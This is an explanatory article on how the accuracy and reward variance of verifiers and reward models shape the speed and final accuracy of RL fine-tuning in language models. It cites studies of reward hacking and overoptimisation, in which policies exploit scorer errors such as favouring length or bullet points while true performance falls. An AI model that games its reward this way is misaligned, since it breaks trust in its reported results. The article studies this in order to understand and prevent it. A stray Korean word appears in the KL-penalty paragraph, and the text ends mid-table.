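# How Reward Model and Verifier Quality Affects Learning Speed and Final Accuracy in RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models

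## How scored answers train a language model, and what makes a scorer good

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers adjust a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the number the reward. The method requires a way to recognise a good answer, but no worked examples of one. The gains can be large. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, raised a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% using rewards based only on the final answer and the format of the response.

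In this phase the policy learns only from the score, so scoring errors become part of its training signal. A matching rule may reject "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5". Unit tests may pass a program that fails on an input they don't cover. How much these errors matter is not obvious. A scorer that is wrong one time in five might only slow learning, since the correct scores outweigh the wrong ones over many repetitions. Or it might push the policy towards whatever the scorer wrongly accepts.

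### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained (the policy) produces several complete answers, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities. The scorer gives every rollout a reward. The training program converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout scored than the others for the same prompt. It then changes the model's parameters slightly so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages become less probable. The next step samples from the updated model.

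DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That comes to more than five million scored answers, too many for people to grade, so the scorer has to be a program or another model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of the update as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

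Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is one of its $G$ rollouts, $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that rollout, and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the rollout more probable. The advantage $A_i$ sets the sign and strength of the move.

The scorer affects this formula only through $A_i$, and the sum covers only answers that the policy wrote. If the policy never writes a correct answer, even a perfect scorer has none to reward. The advantage also applies to the whole rollout, so a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning reinforces that reasoning too.

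### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a matching rule. The prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program extracts the answer and compares it with a key. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Small choices in the rule can matter. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *Tulu 3* found that looking for the answer in three formats instead of one sometimes raised a model's measured score by up to 10 points.

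For code, the scorer runs the program against unit tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output. Tests never cover every input. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that measured pass rates on HumanEval, a common coding benchmark, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers used 80 times as many tests.

When a question has a definite answer that can take many forms, a second language model can judge the response by comparing it with a reference answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules and test cases wherever a question permits them and a model for free-form answers.

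Creative writing and most conversation have no reference answer, so developers usually train a preference reward model for them. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or an AI system mark the better one, and train a model to give each answer a numerical score. A larger difference between two scores means the rater is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. DeepSeek-AI trained the helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1 on 66,000 pairs that another of its language models had compared.

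Training against a preference reward model goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Tulu 3 introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for the same objective with a verifier in the reward model's place. A verifier is any procedure that marks an answer right or wrong, so the term covers matching rules, unit tests, proof checkers and judges that return a verdict. The shared objective, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set it out for RLHF, is to maximise

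$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty helps preserve the model's earlier abilities and keeps its answers similar to those on which developers tested the scorer, but it also limits how much the policy can gain from a good scorer. When the Tulu 3 developers lowered the penalty, the model drifted further and its average score over all benchmarks typically fell. The강도 of the penalty varies widely in practice. DeepSeek-AI used a coefficient of only 0.001, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*,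 dropped the term altogether, in line with other large training runs.

The penalty exists partly because every scorer stands in for the true reward, which is the score that the designer wants to raise, such as real correctness or usefulness to a reader. The proxy reward is the score that training uses. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not raise the true reward. DeepSeek-AI recorded an instance while training against its helpfulness reward model, in which the reward kept rising as the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The developers then used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Hacking requires no intention, because the update reinforces whatever scores above the group's average, regardless of why.

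### A group of eight

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of the group instead, which is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it tends to need many more rollouts per prompt. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

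$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and three are right. A perfect verifier gives 1 to those three and 0 to the other five. The mean reward is 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The table shows how one mistake by the verifier changes these numbers.

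| Verdicts on the eight rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with reward 1 | Advantage with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three right answers accepted, no error | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One wrong answer accepted as well | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One right answer rejected | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The false positive raises one wrong answer's advantage from −0.77 to +1. The update now reinforces that answer as strongly as each right one, whose advantage has shrunk from +1.29 to +1. The false negative lowers one right answer's advantage from +1.29 to −0.58, so the update makes that answer less probable, along with the five wrong ones. The advantages of the two right answers that the verifier accepted rise to +1.73, which partly compensates for the rejected one.

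With no error, right answers average 2.07 above wrong ones. The false positive reduces this gap to 1.60 and the false negative to 1.54. Either mistake therefore removes about a quarter of the push towards right answers, but neither reverses it. The danger of the false positive is that it reinforces one particular wrong answer. If that answer was accepted because of something the policy can repeat, such as a phrase or a layout, the next group will probably contain more answers with the same feature.

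When all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The policy learns nothing from the prompt, whether it solved the problem eight times or never. This happens often. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. Stray verifier errors can also get more weight. If the verifier accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the group has no right answer to compete with it.

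Part of that size comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to groups where nearly all rollouts got the same verdict. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all, and found similar performance. The signs in the table are the same in all three versions because they depend only on which rewards are above the mean.

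### Measures of scorer quality

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. In the group of eight, accepting one of five wrong answers is a false positive rate of 20%, and rejecting one of three right answers is a false negative rate of 33%. Youden's index combines the two rates:

$$J = 1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}$$

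A perfect verifier has $J=1$, while a coin toss or a verifier that accepts everything has $J=0$. A negative value means the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of two verifiers on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems. A matching rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.50. Rad and colleagues derived an equation in which the sign of $J$ alone determines whether a policy improves under random errors.

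The false positive and false negative rates don't measure how many of the policy's answers are right. If a verifier has a false positive rate of 10% and no false negatives, so that $J=0.9$, and the policy solves 5% of its problems, then on average 5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones earn a reward in every 100 rollouts. About two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. $J$ also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. A verifier that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones has the same $J$ of 0.6 as one that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones.

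A more serious omission is the pattern of the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the prompt or answer, such as a keyword or closeness to the correct number. Random errors occur at a constant rate during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the policy may learn to produce or avoid the property. A rate that developers measured before training may then no longer be accurate.

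A preference reward model scores answers on a scale, with no cutoff between acceptance and rejection, so its developers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. $J$ can also be expressed in terms of pairs. If a verifier independently judges one right and one wrong answer, each drawn at random, the probability that it ranks them correctly minus the probability that it ranks them in the wrong order equals $J$. Ties account for the remaining probability.

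Pairwise accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers in the right order, not how far apart the scores are. If one reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both have perfect accuracy as long as the order is right. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmarks contain answers from other sources, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes.

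Reward variance is the variance of the scores over answers that a given policy is likely to produce for a prompt, or equivalently half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. For a verifier that accepts a share $q$ of the rollouts, it equals $q(1-q)$, which is zero exactly when all verdicts agree. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if its reward variance is low. But reward variance doesn't measure whether the scores are correct, and a scorer that assigns random scores can have a high variance. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so comparisons need a common scale. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a benchmark can't list a single value for each reward model.

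### Measures of the result

Accuracy after training normally means the share of problems the policy solves in one attempt, called Pass@1. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most often found that training raised Pass@1 but lowered the share of problems the policy solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Experimenters can compare two scorers by the number of steps that the policy needs to reach a given accuracy, say 60%. They can compare accuracy at a fixed budget, which is what most papers report because their runs all stop at the same step. Or they can try to estimate the ceiling, the accuracy that the policy would approach if training went on indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues separate speed from ceiling by fitting a curve to accuracy $R$ as a function of computing effort $C$:

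$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the effort needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose two runs start at 20%, with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint after 1,000 hours of computing. The second has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint after 3,000 hours. The first run leads by 35% to 30% after 1,000 hours, but the curves cross at 5,000 hours, and the second leads by 51% to 47% at 10,000. Anyone who stopped both runs before 5,000 hours would wrongly pick the one with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals between real training methods, although they varied the algorithm, not the scorer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024),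 a survey, remarks that researchers frequently conflate raising the ceiling with reaching it sooner. A fitted ceiling is an extrapolation, and Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the training data and the kind of task.

All of these measures require a scorer other than the one used in training. In the group of eight, measured accuracy is 50% with the verifier that makes a false positive and 25% with the one that makes a false negative, but true accuracy is 37.5%. Training makes the problem worse because it increases whatever the scorer accepts, including errors. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment with incomplete unit tests, the leaks inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy under separate evaluation differed by only 0.20. New prompts can expose memorisation, but alone they do not solve this problem, because a lenient test suite will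 pass bad programs on new problems too.

For this reason, Egashira and colleagues ran their experiments on arithmetic, where a program can compute the exact answer, and recorded both the true reward and the proxy reward at every step. The gap between the two shows hacking directly. Outside such tasks, the independent scorer also makes errors, and Gupta and Joshi note that papers have reported different scores for the same training method because they used different graders.

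Recording the true reward during training can reveal several effects of a bad scorer, which Egashira and colleagues call delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy runs below that of a policy trained with a perfect verifier but eventually reaches about the same value. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off at a lower value. In a collapse, accuracy falls during training, sometimes to almost nothing. A delay affects only the speed of learning, whereas a plateau or a collapse changes the final accuracy. Experiments can therefore show whether a better scorer improves speed, final accuracy or both, provided that they run long enough to distinguish a delay from a plateau. They can also test which of the measures of scorer quality, if any, would have predicted the result before training began.

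## Preference reward models tested against a simulated true reward

For open-ended answers, the true reward is human judgement, which is too expensive to collect throughout training. Researchers therefore often use a strong reward model in place of people. They train weaker reward models on the strong model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimise a policy against one of the weaker models, whose score is the proxy reward. The strong model also scores the policy's answers, and this score serves as the true reward but is not used in the updates. This design measures only the gap between the weak and strong models, so it can't detect errors in the strong model's predictions of what people want.

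### True reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the experiment that later work builds on. A strong reward model with 6 billion parameters simulated the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train weaker reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the weaker models, either by reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, or by best-of-n, which samples n answers and submits the one that the reward model scores highest.

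With both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge" out of 10 answers, and to a sentence about a tornado out of 100. Between these two answers, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the true score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy (out of 30,000 answers, the top-scoring one was a decent answer about potholes), but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

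The curves depend on $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in true reward, $\alpha$ sets how much each unit of distance adds at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that added gain shrinks. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

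Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of all sizes. The table illustrates the effect with invented coefficients, using $\alpha=0.6$ for both reward models.

| Distance $d$ | True reward gain, weaker reward model ($\beta=0.3$) | True reward gain, better reward model ($\beta=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
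| 2.7 | 0.82 (peak) | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 10 | −0.91 | 1.39 |

At a distance of 1 the two policies are equally good. At 7.4, one is at its best and the other has lost everything it had gained. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ is also a rough measure of training time. On this reading, a better reward model barely changes the early pace of learning. It changes how long the policy keeps improving and how good it gets. (The formula fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

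Random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimisation then selects partly for lucky noise, and the true reward rises by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy:

$$\frac{\text{variance of true score}}{\text{variance of true score}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But the real fraction is never negative, so more optimisation would never hurt. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The policy moves towards this systematic error.

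A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one and peaked at almost the same distance. More preference data helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and four passes over the same data didn't help as much as four times as much data. The formula suggests that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model along the way would help a lot, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

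Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. The KL divergence $K$ sets a separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

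$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Data also has strongly diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about a quarter. The assumption of independent answers is crude, since real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. Still, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the starting model's answers, so the law still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

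### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size and training data, but developers usually choose between finished reward models by their pairwise accuracy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well that accuracy predicts the results of optimising against a reward model. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the true reward directly.

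Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in PPO results. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce quite different policies.

This shouldn't happen under the independent-noise model above, where accuracy determines the outcome. If the accuracy is $a$, the real share of the apparent gain is $\sin^2(\pi(a-\tfrac12))$, which is 21% at 65% accuracy and 50% at 75%. In the best-of-n runs, Wen and colleagues found reward models that clearly departed from the predicted relation. There was hardly any overoptimisation with one model as the true reward, but with another, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy.

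How researchers measure accuracy also matters:

- **Which answers they compare.** PPO results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a top-ranked and a middling answer. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better. PPO changes the policy more, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks very good answers.
- **How many answers they use per prompt.** Going from two to five raised the rank correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67.
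- **Which prompts they use.** The correlation with PPO results weakened steadily as the researchers rewrote more of the test prompts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results.
- **How strongly training holds the policy back.** In a separate set of PPO runs, raising the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.67. At 0.1 it slipped to 0.63.

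Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance (49% to 69% accuracy), factuality (64% to 77%) and completeness (44% to 70%). On all three tasks and for all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

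This experiment is too limited to support broad conclusions. The largest T5 model in the study has under a billion parameters. Three other reward models scored the final policies, but their accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the best models under test, so a policy that really improved could easily have received a lower score. Chen and colleagues also varied accuracy mainly by training the reward models for different lengths of time, from as few as 2 steps to more than 5,000, which can change the size and spread of the scores as well as the accuracy. They suggest that the best reward models encouraged exploration by giving more varied scores, but for factuality the best one's scores varied less. The experiment does show that accuracy wasn't a reliable guide in this setting, but not that errors help.

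However, reward model errors can in principle help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy wrongly counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, even though errors vary in how they affect training.

### Human votes as the test

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the simulated judge with real people. They used nine well-known reward models to train separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each reward model. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

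Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is not online reinforcement learning. The starting model wrote one set of 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model ranked highest served as the preferred answer, and a lower-ranked one served as the rejected answer. DPO then made the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Because the policy never received scores for new answers during training, it had less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. DPO can still lead to such exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

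The best of the nine policies scored 1216 on the Arena's scale and the worst scored 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The untrained model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement beyond the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues checked which measurements would have predicted this ranking. Pairwise accuracy on human votes did best, and their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. A reward model's performance in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This fits the idea that optimisation exploits weak spots. But there were only nine reward models, and their accuracies ranged only from 56.6% to 66.6%. A baseline that favours longer answers got 59.8%, ahead of three of the nine. One of those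 three, with 59.1%, produced a policy that scored 1200, while a reward model with 62.4% produced one that scored 1176.

*RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models and still a common reference point, did worse. Among the nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, so this result is limited evidence about whether the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones, but it does suggest that RewardBench rankings were useless for choosing among the top models.

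### RewardBench 2 and the effect of a mismatch

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the same model was used to choose the best of 16 sampled answers.

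The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same early version of Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The two right-hand columns of the table use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
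| Nine good ones built on Tulu 3 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three built on Tulu 3 with deliberately corrupted data | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 | 49.8, 39.7 and 20.8 |
| Two built on Tulu 3 but trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The first two rows show why studies of accuracy can reach opposite conclusions. Across all twelve reward models in those rows, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.88. Among the nine good ones it is −0.25, which is probably noise, given so few runs and such small differences. A reward model that did slightly worse than guessing left the policy where it started, and one that was nearly always wrong ruined it. Above a score of about 50, higher accuracy did not improve the PPO result. Frick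 and colleagues compared only reward models that were already good, while Wen and colleagues deliberately included bad ones, so it isn't surprising that accuracy looked more useful in one study than in the other.

The three Llama-based reward models in the last row have the highest benchmark scores and are the best at picking among 16 answers from the Tulu policy, but training the same policy on their rewards barely improved it. They can rank the answers the policy writes at the start, but presumably become less reliable as PPO moves it further away. Best-of-16 corresponds to a small shift, with a KL divergence of only 1.8. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own model family, but they didn't establish that this causes the poor PPO results. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

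Wen and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. When they measured accuracy on answers from the model they were going to train, its rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and with best-of-n results it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. But all ten of their reward models came from the same base model as the policy, so there was no mismatch like the one that hurt Malik and colleagues' runs. Their test also used answers from the policy before training, which aren't the ones that matter most later in training.

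The length of training probably hides further differences between the reward models. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, with a KL penalty of 0.05. On Gao and colleagues' curves, that checkpoint would be at the peak or before it, so any later decline is left out. Two reward models that both take a policy to a score of 60 would look equal even if training with one of them for another thousand steps would sharply lower that score. The flat result for the nine good reward models is therefore evidence about policies whose training stops before their performance declines.

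*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, training a Qwen3-8B policy against each. The reward models had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, and 65.2% and 65.1%. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on separate tests while the other collapsed.

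Lai and colleagues compared the two reward models' reasoning by having Gemini 3 Pro check how often a correct verdict rested on a wrong reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because of its bullet points. For the reward model behind the collapse, this happened in 59%, 37% and 62% of correct verdicts on the three benchmarks, against 40%, 20% and 37% for the other. This plausibly explains the collapse, because a reward model that favors bullet points will often be right on a benchmark where good answers happen to have them, but a policy can add bullet points to any answer. However, the two reward models also differ in other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded against them.

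Newer benchmarks try to predict downstream performance better by testing against trained policies from the start. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

A highly accurate judge may also not train the best policy, even when there is no reward hacking. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of test answers, but a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained the best policy. In eight groups of four rollouts from late in training, the larger judge gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group, which left GRPO little to learn from. This is a small sample, but the pattern is what Razin and colleagues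 would predict from low reward variance.

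## A perfectly accurate reward model that trains slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give a policy very little to learn from. Razin et al. (NeurIPS 2025) studied how much this slows training.

Suppose a policy writes one of four answers to a prompt, each with probability 1/4. A is truly better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than D. Two scorers agree on that order:

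| Scorer | A | B | C | D | Pairwise accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.085 |
| Narrow | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 100% | 0.0000085 |

If training subtracts the average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, answer A gets an advantage of +0.4 from the wide scorer and +0.004 from the narrow one. The narrow scorer gives a policy gradient in the same direction but a hundredth as large. If the wide scores equal the true reward, the true reward at first rises 100 times more slowly under the narrow scorer.

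### Three theorems on training time

Razin and colleagues measure speed by $t_\gamma$, the training time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Their proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The central theorem sets a minimum time:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

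Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the average is over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The minimum applies to a gain in any reward, including the true one, and to any model that generates text token by token. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum tenfold.

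The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient of the average reward shrinks along with the reward variance. That result alone doesn't rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient stays small for a long time. The theorem doesn't imply that high variance makes training fast, and it can't be used to predict the number of training steps because $c$ is hard to compute for a real network.

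The other two theorems concern a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. Real networks generalise between similar answers, and a tabular policy doesn't. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes $t_\gamma$ longer than any time one cares to name. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, for which

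$$t_\gamma=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is some good answer. With 1,000 possible answers, this second reward model may rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly. It gives $y^+$ the top score and puts all the other answers near the bottom in the wrong order. The policy moves to $y^+$ anyway, and the mistakes among the low scores hardly matter. The accurate model is slow because it squeezes all its scores into a tiny interval, like the narrow scorer above. The proof works for almost any two accuracies, so accuracy alone doesn't determine speed. It gives no reason to think that accurate reward models are usually slow.

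The last theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Two policies can have the same average true reward but differ in how often they produce two good answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. One produces $y_1$ with probability at least some constant and $y_2$ with probability at most $1/T^2$, and the other does the reverse. A reward model that gives a high score only to $y_1$ trains the first policy in bounded time, but the second takes time at least of order $T$. A reward model that gives a high score only to $y_2$ has the opposite effect.

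All three theorems are about speed, but narrow scores can also change where training ends if there is a KL penalty. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Dividing all scores by 100 therefore has the same effect on the end point as making the penalty 100 times stronger. In the four-answer example with $\lambda=0.05$, the best policy under the wide scorer writes A 99.7% of the time. Under the narrow scorer, it writes A only 27% of the time, however long training runs. The narrow scorer would only slow learning if there were no KL penalty, but with the penalty it limits final accuracy.

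### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They sampled two answers per prompt and did three runs for each reward model.

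Five of the reward models differed only in the share of training prompts, from 0% to 100%, whose answer pairs were written by the starting policy. The remaining prompts came with UltraFeedback's own answers, and ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. The sixth, perfectly accurate model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
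|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
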